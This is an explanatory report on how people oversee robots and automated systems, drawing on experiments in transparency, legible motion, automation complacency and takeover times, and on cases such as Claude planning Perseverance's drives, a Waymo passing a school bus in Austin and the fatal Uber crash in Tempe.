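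The form of a question also affects how much it clears up. *CIRRA* (2026) describes a household robot that offers a short list of likely meanings when it can't match a phrase to one skill and one location. The robot in *CLARA* (2026) generates a picture of the outcome it is aiming for, so that someone who says "clean this room" can check it. Users preferred the system that asked questions to one based on Google's Gemini 2.0. A picture of a bare table would probably remind the woman of her wine, even if she hadn't thought about it when she spoke.

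Robots can sometimes resolve an ambiguity without asking. The robot in Xu, Lan and colleagues' *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (2026) responds to "I'm thirsty" by exploring its surroundings for cups or drinks. A robot can see that there is wine in the glass, but not whether anyone still wants it. It would have to ask, or infer the answer from the woman's earlier instructions.

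### Planning a drive on Mars

Because of the long signal delay, a Mars rover can't get a quick answer during a drive, so people have to find mistakes in the plan before they send it.

*NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 2026) describes how the laboratory, which operates the rover, usually plans a drive. Human "drivers" study the terrain and the rover's status data, then sketch a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. At each waypoint the rover takes up a new set of instructions. The team sends the plan through NASA's Deep Space Network for the rover to carry out. Between waypoints, the rover's AutoNav software can steer around obstacles, but it has only the view from the rover's position and can't plan far ahead.

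On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Mars rover Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, it built each path from ten-metre segments, reviewed and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language.

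The engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables to test whether the commands would work with the rover's software and to predict where it would go and what hazards it might meet. They also reviewed the route themselves. Ground-level photographs, which Claude had not received, showed sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more precisely there. Sand is a serious danger to rovers. An earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

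JPL describes the AI's route as created "without the input of human route planners". If Anthropic is right about the changes, this is true of the draft but not of the final plan. Claude also did its planning on Earth, so the rover could do no more on its own than before. The method changed how much work people had to do beforehand. Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, reports that JPL's engineers expect it to halve the time they spend planning routes.

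## Do explanations help people and robots work with less intervention?

Perseverance's engineers had time to check a plan before the rover moved, but people who supervise robots nearby or over a live link may have only seconds to decide whether to step in. A supervisor who sees a delivery robot turn away from its destination might take the controls. If she knew it was avoiding a closed bridge, she could leave it alone. But an explanation takes time to read, and a convincing explanation of a bad plan may stop her from intervening when she should.

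The delivery robot could report what it is doing and will do next ("turning left into Mill Lane"), give its reason ("the bridge is closed"), or state how confident it is ("90 percent sure that the lane is clear"). Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, calls the reports "transparency" and the reasons "explanation". Researchers who study operators of unmanned vehicles usually call both "transparency". Many follow a three-level model described in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. The first level covers the machine's goals and proposed actions, the second covers the reasoning behind its advice, and the third covers the outcome it projects if the person follows the advice, including any uncertainty.

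### Movement that reveals the goal

A robot can also show its intention by the way it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguished predictable movement from legible movement. Predictable movement is what a person who knows the robot's goal would expect, and it is usually short and direct. Legible movement lets someone who doesn't know the goal work it out early, usually because the robot exaggerates its movement.

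Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the left of two cups that stand 30 centimetres apart, each 50 centimetres from the arm's hand. Dragan and her co-authors assume that an observer expects the arm to move efficiently, and so will guess the cup for which the path so far looks less wasteful. The table shows the total length of the path to each cup if the hand went straight there from its current position.

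| Movement so far | Total path to left cup | Total path to right cup |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm straight towards the left cup | 50 cm | 55.5 cm |
| 22 cm, swinging out to the left | 51.5 cm | 61.8 cm |

Swinging out makes the reach 1.5 centimetres longer but nearly doubles the difference between the two totals, so the observer can guess with more confidence that the arm is reaching for the left cup. If the arm were heading for the wrong cup, she would also have more time to stop it.

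Exaggerating a robot's path helps people infer its goal only up to a point. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limited how surprising a path could be. In tests with novices, exaggeration within this limit made the robot's goal clearer, but exaggeration beyond it confused people and made them less confident that they knew what the robot intended. Designers also have to choose which intention to show. Someone walking towards a robot in a corridor probably cares more about which side it will pass on than about its destination, and *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) set out to test this hypothesis.

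### Explaining only the difference

Movement can show where a robot is going, but not why it chose a strange route. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) considers cases where the robot and the person have different models of the task, so the robot's best plan may look wrong to the person. In model reconciliation, the software looks for the smallest change to the person's model that would make the robot's plan the best one there too, and the robot explains only that change.

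The paper's example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arms and lower its torso before it drives. A person who doesn't know this expects it to set off immediately, and may think it has misunderstood her when it starts folding up. She only needs to learn that Fetch can't drive with its arms out, which makes "tuck, then move" the shortest plan in her model too. If she is also wrong about the battery's charge, the robot leaves that out of its explanation unless it affects the plan.

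The robot could instead do what the person expects. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a later study with the same main title, calls this an explicable plan. A cleaning robot might start at the door because its owner expects it to, although starting at the window would be quicker. This avoids the need for an explanation but makes the robot somewhat less efficient. Fetch doesn't have this option because it can't carry out the plan its user expects.

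Model reconciliation normally treats the robot's model as correct. But *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) points out that an explanation can also reveal an error in the robot's model. For example, if a hospital robot explains a detour by saying a door is locked, a nurse who knows the door is open can correct the robot. That one correction might prevent the same detour on every later trip.

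The early method also assumed that the robot already had the person's model in a formal notation. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic for robots that assist people, because users would find it cumbersome to supply everything they believe. They may not even know that the robot has failed to recognise an object. The paper's method explains such gaps without a full model of the user. In *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), the robot offers an explanation, learns about the person's model from her reply, and tries again. Each round takes her time, so this probably suits planning before a long task better than an emergency.

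### What a rescue robot should report

In one of Verhagen's experiments, 72 people each worked with a virtual robot to find and rescue victims in a simulated building. The robot behaved the same way for everyone but communicated in one of four styles. Each person did the task twice, once when they and the robot had separate lists of victims, and once when they shared a list and the robot needed help with some victims. Verhagen paused the task to ask questions such as where the robot was and which rooms it had searched.

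| What the robot communicated | Correct answers, separate lists | Correct answers, shared list |
|---|---|---|
| Only requests for help | 18% | 56% |
| Actions and findings | 42% | 59% |
| Actions, findings and reasons | 47% | 71% |
| Most reasons only once, and fewer messages when time was short | 44% | 69% |

With separate lists, all three communicative robots left people much better informed than the nearly silent one. People already paid more attention to the robot when the list was shared, and only the robot that always gave reasons left them significantly better informed than the nearly silent one.

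People trusted the robot more, and rated their understanding of it higher, when it reported its actions. Neither measure rose significantly further when the robot also gave reasons. Verhagen reported no significant effect of communication style on workload or team performance.

Giving reasons did change how people divided the work. Participants who found a victim left the rescue to the robot more often if it gave reasons than if it was nearly silent. Verhagen suggests that people were more willing to let the robot finish when they had read that it was going to a room to collect a particular victim. This is the hoped-for benefit, but the experiment can't show whether people would also have left too much to a faulty robot, because this one asked for help with what it couldn't do instead of getting it wrong.

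### Accepting good advice and catching bad advice

Researchers can measure over-reliance, here meaning accepting a machine's wrong advice, only if the machine is sometimes wrong. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 simulated missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Conditions such as rain could change all three. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time.

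For half the missions, students saw only how the program weighted the three factors. For the other half, they also saw how it had calculated each score, so they could compare its figures with the map and spot a condition it had missed or miscalculated.

| | Weights only | Weights and calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time per correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
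| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one for rejecting wrong advice. In 100 missions, 75 recommendations were right and 25 were wrong, so these rates give about 82 or 83 correct choices with the weights alone and 86 or 87 with the calculations. Almost all the improvement came from accepting good advice. With the calculations, students also trusted the program more and worked faster, but they still followed 27 percent of the wrong recommendations, even though the evidence of the error was on the screen.

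People might check more carefully if the machine gave them information without recommending anything. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this with 142 students and a similar task. Without a recommendation, students were slightly better at judging whether the information was accurate (94 percent compared with 93), but they chose the right vehicle in fewer missions (85 percent compared with 89).

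Giving people more detail did not always add to their work. Students who saw only the program's final scores took 19.9 seconds per correct decision, while those who also saw how it had calculated them took 15.7 seconds and reported a lower workload. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to simple graphical symbols. A partial explanation may also leave people to work out the rest themselves. Students with no extra information were still the fastest, at 14.2 seconds.

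Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether explanations help people catch errors. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, includes a study in which greater transparency helped people accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones. Tatasciore and her co-authors cite another in which greater transparency made people more likely to agree with the machine and worse at telling good advice from bad.

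People's expectations of the machine may explain some of the disagreement. Tatasciore and her co-authors also describe an earlier experiment in which researchers told people beforehand how reliable the advice would be. Explanations helped people reject wrong advice when they knew its reliability was lower, but didn't stop them from over-relying on it when they knew its reliability was high. People who expect mistakes have a reason to examine an explanation, while those who expect good advice may take the explanation as further proof that the advice is sound.

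### Stating confidence

A statement of confidence could show people when to check. About half of the students in Tatasciore's study saw whether the program was "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They had learned that these labels meant 90 percent and 60 percent, and the figures were accurate.

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
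| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Time per correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |

When the program showed lower confidence, students were slower and more willing to reject its advice, whether it was right or wrong. Students who saw the program's confidence did no better overall than those who didn't. This makes sense because advice that is 60 percent reliable is still more likely to be right than wrong, so a person who can't check it should accept it. Showing the program's confidence therefore improves decisions only if it prompts a check that can find the error.

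Tatasciore and her colleagues summarise an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Updated confidence information did reduce the pilots' over-reliance, but many of them rejected all advice given with low confidence, including advice that was right.

### Explanations that lead people to step in

Sometimes an explanation should lead to more intervention. In another of Verhagen's experiments, 72 people supervised simulated firefighting robots that faced decisions such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue a badly injured victim. Software rated each decision's moral sensitivity from zero to six. The robots made the less sensitive decisions and passed the rest to the human, who could reassign any decision. Each person worked with one robot that made decisions rated up to 3.5 and another that made those rated up to 5.

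All the participants saw the rating. One group also saw how much each factor had contributed to it, and another also saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. Compared with the other groups, people who saw the consequences more often overrode the robot's choice of who should decide, mainly by making the decisions themselves. The breakdown of the rating had no such effect. With the more autonomous robot, the difference was greatest for the most sensitive decisions.

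Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring only trust would have missed the effect. The explanation of consequences also lowered the robot's practical autonomy, because the robot made fewer decisions by itself.

Whether the extra interventions were right depends on who should decide. Verhagen set the appropriate limit for the robot at a rating of 4.2, the point at which people in a preliminary survey became uncomfortable letting a machine decide. By that standard, people still intervened too little. With the more autonomous robot, they took back only about 27 percent of the decisions above the limit. The type of explanation did not significantly affect the share of victims rescued, but most participants rescued every victim, so there was little room for improvement.

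### Explaining things to the robot

A person can also give a robot reasons. Suppose the woman whose robot is clearing her table says "Leave the glass." The robot's software could use this sentence to stop the arm, change the goal for the evening, or set a rule for later dinners. If a language model does the planning, the software might store the sentence and add it to future requests to the model. If the robot works with rewards, the software might turn the sentence into a penalty for removing glasses. Engineers could also use recorded corrections to train the robot.

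The sentence doesn't show how far the correction applies. If she adds "I'm still drinking", the robot can better decide what to do next time.

| At the next dinner | Rule: "never take glasses" | Rule: "leave that one glass tonight" | Rule: "leave what people haven't finished" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-full glass | Leaves it | Takes it | Leaves it |
| Empty glass | Leaves it | Takes it | Takes it |
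| Half-eaten dessert | Takes it | Takes it | Leaves it |

"Leave the glass" fits all three rules, but the reason favours the last one. A robot that adopted that rule could handle all three cases without another correction.

The robot can still misunderstand her even when she gives a reason. It might conclude that it should leave only drinks, and take the dessert. It might leave the glass out all night because nobody told it the wine was finished. If she says "not that one" a second too late, the arm may already have moved on to a plate, and the software could apply her words to that instead. The robot can reduce the risk by stating the rule it has inferred ("I'll leave unfinished food and drink") and letting her correct it, although this takes a little more of her time.

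A lack of correction is also hard to interpret, as one experiment shows. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people watch a robot arm place coloured shapes into matching holes 64 times. Participants could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they wanted. They believed it was learning from them, but it followed preset paths. Without corrections, it would have succeeded 75 percent of the time for half the participants and 25 percent for the others.

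People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the worse robot and were more likely to give the better one corrections it didn't need. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite, that people would trust the better robot too much and miss its mistakes. The worse robot was heading for an error in 48 of the 64 trials, so some people may have tired of correcting it. Many learning methods treat a lack of correction as approval. A robot using such a method would learn that some of its mistakes were acceptable, and the robot that most needed correcting would be misled most. Spoken corrections could have the same problem, since a person who says nothing may be satisfied, distracted or fed up.

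### When an explanation is worth the time

Verhagen also built a system for a small wheeled robot that searched cardboard rooms for waste bins with sad faces, which represented victims. The camera image was blurred to imitate smoke. The operator marked doors, victims and obstacles on a map, and the robot proposed three destinations, with a chart of the reasons for each. After the operator chose one, the robot drove there by itself. Four people tried this system and ordinary joystick control for up to 15 minutes each.

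| Median of four people | Joystick | Robot proposes and explains |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 3 | 0.5 |
| Rooms explored | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Victims found | 75% | 33% |

These four people found the joystick frustrating and liked the robot's suggestions, but two of them hardly used the chart. Another 26 people, who only watched videos, thought the new system would give the operator more work and less awareness of the situation. Because the system changed both the robot's autonomy and its explanations, the experiment can't show how much the explanations slowed people down. But the robot had to stop for a decision after every short drive, so no explanation could have let the operator leave it alone for longer.

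When a robot is allowed to continue by itself, the fan-out formula gives a rough way to compare the benefit of an explanation with the time it takes to read. The supervisor in the earlier example can handle only five robots because she expects each to last four minutes alone, when it could last nine. Suppose each robot shows her its plan for the next nine minutes and why it predicts no trouble, and reading this lengthens each interaction from 1 minute to 1.25 minutes. If she then leaves each robot alone for the full nine minutes, she can handle (9 + 1.25) ÷ 1.25, or about eight robots. But a supervisor who already knew that the robots could last nine minutes would go from ten robots to eight, because she would spend time reading what she already knew.

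An explanation is therefore most likely to let a robot work alone for longer if the supervisor has been checking the robot too often and the explanation shows her what will happen before her next check. An explanation mainly adds work when she already knows what the robot will do or has to approve each step anyway. If the robot's forecast is wrong, a persuasive explanation may keep her from checking the robot when she needs to intervene.

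Robots can reduce the burden of explanations by not repeating them. In Verhagen's rescue task with a shared list, people whose robot gave most reasons only once answered 69 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 71 percent for those who received the reasons every time.

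## How reliable are people as overseers of robots?

An explanation helps a supervisor only if she is paying attention. To correct a robot's mistake, she has to notice it, understand it, decide whether to step in, and act before the harm is done. If she succeeded at each step 90 percent of the time, and the steps were independent, she would correct only about 66 percent of the robot's mistakes (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

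Automation can make oversight harder. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the rest, which may be the hardest parts, to human operators. Designers often bring in a machine because people are unreliable, then ask a person to check that the machine is working. Operators have little to do for long periods, so their attention drifts and their skills fade. When they have to take over, something unusual has gone wrong and they need more skill than before. Bainbridge concluded that the automation that fails least may need the most spending on operator training. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, but a safety driver in a self-driving test car has much the same job.

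### Noticing

Automation complacency is poor monitoring of a machine by a person who has come to expect it to work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people spent four 30-minute sessions on a simulated flight. In the main task, they steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges and corrected faults. They also had to catch the faults the software missed.

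*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what was probably the first of the two experiments. 24 adults took part, and 16 faults occurred every ten minutes. For half of the first group, the software always caught 14 of the 16 faults, and for the other half it always caught nine. For the second group, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. All the participants knew that the software was imperfect.

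In the first ten minutes, people did about equally well whether their software's reliability varied or stayed steady. After 40 minutes, those whose software varied were catching more than 80 percent of the faults it missed, while those with steady software still caught far fewer. Whether the steady software was good or bad made no significant difference. In the last 20 minutes, the software stopped working. The people used to steady software improved, but they never caught up with the others.

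When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. Complacency in the main task therefore seems to be less an inability to pay attention than a choice about where to direct it. That choice was more reasonable for people whose software caught 14 faults than for those whose software caught nine.

An overseer who misses many failures can still be useful. If the software catches 14 faults out of 16 and a person catches one of the other two, together they catch 94 percent, compared with 87.5 percent for the software alone. But even the better software in this experiment left 12 faults an hour for the person to find. A safety driver may finish a shift without intervening, so she gets less practice at spotting failures and has less reason to expect one.

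Research on ordinary drivers is less clear. A driver using SAE Level 2 automation has to watch the road throughout. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe the findings as mixed overall, though some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road when the automation was on.

Sometimes the overseer is attentive but the robot doesn't provide the information she needs. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) interviewed people who directed several search robots at once. One said he wanted an alert when a robot's motor failed, because he couldn't tell until he checked that robot and saw that it hadn't moved.

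### Understanding what has gone wrong

A person who notices that a robot has stopped may still not know what it was doing or what state it is in. Researchers call this knowledge "situation awareness". Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise a 2014 meta-analysis by three of them and another colleague. It statistically combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A machine has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the job in place of a person.

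More automation improved routine work but made recovery worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

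A correlation of +1 would mean that the measure rose with every increase in automation in every experiment, and 0 would mean no overall pattern. Because the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment instead of measuring the size of the differences, the table shows how consistently people's recovery worsened as automation increased, but not by how much.

The trade-off was strongest in the six experiments comparing software that only analysed information with software that also chose an action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery, although only some of the six measured recovery. This suggests, for example, that an operator who picks a route from the robot's map is better prepared for a failure than one whose robot picks the route.

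Most of the people in these experiments were students doing simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same effect among licensed nuclear operators, who worked through realistic procedures in a full simulator of a power plant. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness rose, and their performance after a failure did not get measurably worse. In a separate article, they argue that complex technical systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers can't assume that laboratory results will carry over.

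Wickens and colleagues reply that the nuclear study was not a proper test. In the simulated failures, a valve in the plant did not close, but the software assisting the crew kept working. The study also had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to detect a difference. Its measure of awareness recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew what the readings were. The operators' own ratings, however, fitted the lumberjack effect.

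The objection about the valve is strong, because helpful software should make it easier to deal with a fault elsewhere. But it only removes the evidence against the lumberjack effect among professionals, without supplying evidence for it. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they call the question open. The effect is therefore a better guide to how a hospital porter would cope with a failed delivery robot than to how an experienced engineer would.

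### Deciding whether to step in

An operator who steps in too early may interrupt a robot that was about to solve the problem. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 people supervised a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven knew something about robotics or AI but were new to the simulator, and five were experienced. The robot's movements came from a recording, so everyone saw the same behaviour. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by marking a place for the robot to drive to. The researchers later ran the simulation forward from that point to see how much the robot would have explored.

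Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate or experienced people, who gave the robot more time to free itself. The robot explored more with help from the intermediate and experienced groups than it did alone. Help from novices made no significant difference, and some of their interventions left the robot worse off. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for experienced people and 4.2 for the intermediate group. Only 19 of the 27 people gave a rating, but the result suggests that operators should not be left to decide for themselves when they have had enough training.

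In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious difficulty until near the end, when it went back along a tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a shorter new one. Few people noticed this mistake, since a robot driving smoothly in the wrong direction looks fine, unlike one pressed against a wall.

This experiment was small, with only five experienced people and one intervention per tunnel. Robinson and colleagues tested real robots, but with only two operators, who had each taken part in about 100 earlier missions. Teams of three or four robots had 30 minutes to find 16 objects, such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin representing a survivor. In six missions, the operator could direct the robots however he liked. In the other six, on the same courses, the robots explored on their own and he could only confirm the objects they reported. Safety staff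 followed the robots in every mission and could stop them.

| Total or average for six missions | Operator directs | Robots explore alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Emergency stops for safety | 2 | 3 |
| Average wait before the operator reviewed a find | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |

The results for individual missions add up to 79 objects for the robots alone, not 81. The total of 81 seems to include two objects that they found after time ran out.

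Most of the operators' advantage came from one course, where an obstacle had created a narrow gap. The robots working alone got stuck in one area and found 7 objects, while the operator got his robots past the gap and they found 14. Across the other five pairs of missions, the robots found 76 objects with an operator and 72 without. The difference between two emergency stops and three is too small to show that operators made the robots safer.

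The operators said some of their interventions were unnecessary. One gave a robot hints about where to go but didn't think it needed them, and another time he partly blamed a bad mood for his urge to intervene. On one course, the robots alone found all 16 objects four minutes sooner than the team with an operator. Intervening had also done damage in a cave before the experiment, when operators who lacked confidence in the robots took manual control and made them roll over.

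These interviews suggest that an expert should step in when the robot is stuck, heading for danger or missing a large area, and otherwise leave it alone. Both operators said that watching the robots work unaided had made them more willing to leave them alone. This rule is harder for a novice to follow, because she can't yet tell a robot that is stuck from one that is working slowly.

### Acting in time

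Most research on how fast people can take over from a machine concerns cars. Takeover time usually runs from a request to take over, or a visible hazard, to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. The average takeover time in this work was 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 76 metres in that time.

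Drivers' average time to take over ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experiments. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where drivers did not have to hurry, so it doesn't show how long they needed. Zhang and colleagues therefore want researchers to distinguish how fast drivers can take over from how fast they choose to.

In experiments on automated driving, drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had experienced an earlier takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing something that made them look away. Age had no consistent effect.

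A manufacturer that timed its warnings for the average driver would give many others too little time to take over. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers talking on the phone in moderate traffic took 3.70 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 0.97 seconds. If their times followed a bell curve, a 4-second warning would be too short for about 38 percent of them, and a 5-second warning would be too short for about 9 percent. Takeover times usually have a longer tail of slow drivers than a bell curve does, so a safe warning would have to come even earlier.

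Drivers who are warned very early may instead see no danger and treat the request to take over as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the particular driver will need in the current situation, then add a buffer. They cite a broad pattern across 100 articles, in which takeovers went better with more time up to a point and then worse. They do not offer a tested formula for the prediction or the buffer.

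These figures also leave out two of the four steps, noticing the problem and understanding it. A driver who touches the brake after 2.7 seconds has not necessarily understood what is happening. And when a study measures from the car's request to take over, the car has already detected the problem for the driver. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that in real driving with Level 2 systems, drivers start many takeovers without a request. In those cases, the time the driver needs to notice the problem comes on top of the laboratory figure.

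### A wrong answer in Austin

Waymo's remote agents don't have to watch continuously, because the car alerts them when it needs advice. One of them still made a serious mistake in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, has published preliminary findings on the incident.

According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus stopped to pick up children at about 7:55 am, in daylight and clear weather. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended, and Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus from behind.

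The Waymo sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No." The Waymo drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind followed it, and nobody was hurt.

The findings do not explain why the agent said no. The agent may have missed the lights in the video, looked at the wrong vehicle or misread the question. The question also covered both whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so the answer didn't show which part the agent had got wrong. The passing cars may have made stopping seem unnecessary. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that those cars prompted the Waymo's question.

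The agent did not have to notice the problem or act quickly, because the car had already stopped safely and requested advice. The agent's advice then led the car to pass illegally. Waymo's cars can reject advice, but this one followed it.

Human error was only part of Waymo's problem with school buses. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the US road safety regulator opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around it near children who were getting off. Shepardson reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year by the time Waymo recalled its software in December. Waymo said a software fault had contributed. The company had refused the school district's request to keep its cars away from schools at the start and end of the day until it fixed the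 problem. If it had agreed, its cars would have completed fewer trips, but they would have depended less on software and human agents that could both make mistakes around school buses.

### A lapse of attention in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself with a safety driver at the wheel hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's final report, published in 2019, found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but had never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber relied on the safety driver to brake in an emergency, but the system gave the driver no useful warning.

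The driver had been looking at her phone. She spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road, and she looked up only about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. It named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

It also blamed Uber. Some months earlier, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. In Bainbridge's terms, this left one person to do a job that people do badly. A camera recorded the driver, but Uber rarely checked the recordings.

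The safety driver in Tempe failed at the first of the four steps, so she had almost no chance to attempt the others. The agent in Austin answered the car's question incorrectly. Monitoring the driver's gaze could have helped in Tempe, but similar monitoring might have made no difference in Austin if the agent was looking straight at the bus. A clearer question or a second opinion could have helped in Austin, but not in Tempe, where the car never detected that it needed help.

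In Tempe, nobody stopped the car when it was making a mistake, whereas in Austin the car was doing the right thing until a person gave it false information. A company that counted only missed interventions would overlook errors like the one in Austin.

### Harm that people prevent

Accident reports make oversight look less reliable than it is, because they leave out the crashes that safety drivers prevented. In 2020, Waymo published some evidence on such cases from about 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all with a safety driver. Whenever the driver took over, engineers could simulate what the car and other road users would have done otherwise. The cars had 18 actual collisions or minor contacts, and another 29 occurred in the simulations.

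If the simulations are right, safety drivers prevented more contacts than actually happened. Many of the 29 simulated contacts would have been minor, and the number depends on Waymo's own assumptions about how other people would have reacted. Still, the result suggests that trained people who are paying attention can catch a substantial share of a test car's mistakes. The study couldn't show how often an unnecessary takeover created a new danger.

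In one of Robinson's search missions, a robot started to climb a steep ramp, and safety staff stopped it before it could fall. In another, nobody was allowed to redirect a four-legged robot, and it walked into long grass and fell over. The operator said afterwards that he would have moved it away, though he wasn't sure how much that would have helped.

### Remedies

Training works better if people experience failures instead of only hearing about them. In 2008, the psychologists Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people use a program that diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the program make mistakes during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had not, but still did not check everything they should have. For search robots, Robinson's operators recommended almost the reverse, that new recruits watch the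 robots succeed on their own. Both could be right, because a novice who intervenes too early needs to see what the robot can do, while one who has stopped checking needs to see it fail.

Seeded faults are errors that a company deliberately inserts to keep overseers alert. Airport security software does this by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage. The best support for the idea among the studies here is indirect. In Parasuraman's experiment, people watched more carefully when the software's reliability varied. But the software made no more mistakes for the alert group than for the others, taking the good and bad versions together, so the benefit came from the variation and not from extra errors.

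Seeding faults in a car on a public road would be reckless, but a company could easily mix recorded scenes with known answers into the live questions it sends to remote agents. This would also measure how often agents are wrong. If they answered 3,000 test questions about school buses without a mistake, the company could be about 95 percent confident that their error rate on such questions was below 1 in 1,000. The test would have to include hard cases, such as a bus that other cars are passing.

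A company could also ask two agents whenever a wrong answer would be dangerous. If each were wrong once in 100 times and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong only once in 10,000. But a blurred picture or a confusing question could mislead both, so the real improvement would be smaller. The second agent would also take staff time, which the company could limit by asking for a second opinion only when the first agent says the car can pass a possible school bus.

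Some of the oldest research on attention supports shorter shifts. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, a task he designed to resemble monitoring a radar screen. People missed more jumps after the first half-hour, but alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest prevented the decline. In the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, complacency appeared after about 20 minutes. A break may restore a tired person's attention, but it is less clear that it would change the expectations of someone who has learned that the machine rarely fails.

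Another option is to give some of the work back to people. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, people alternated between doing a task by hand for ten minutes and letting software do it for ten minutes. They showed no lasting loss of performance when they returned to manual control. This is encouraging for skills, but they went only ten minutes without practice, while a safety driver or a remote agent might go for weeks.

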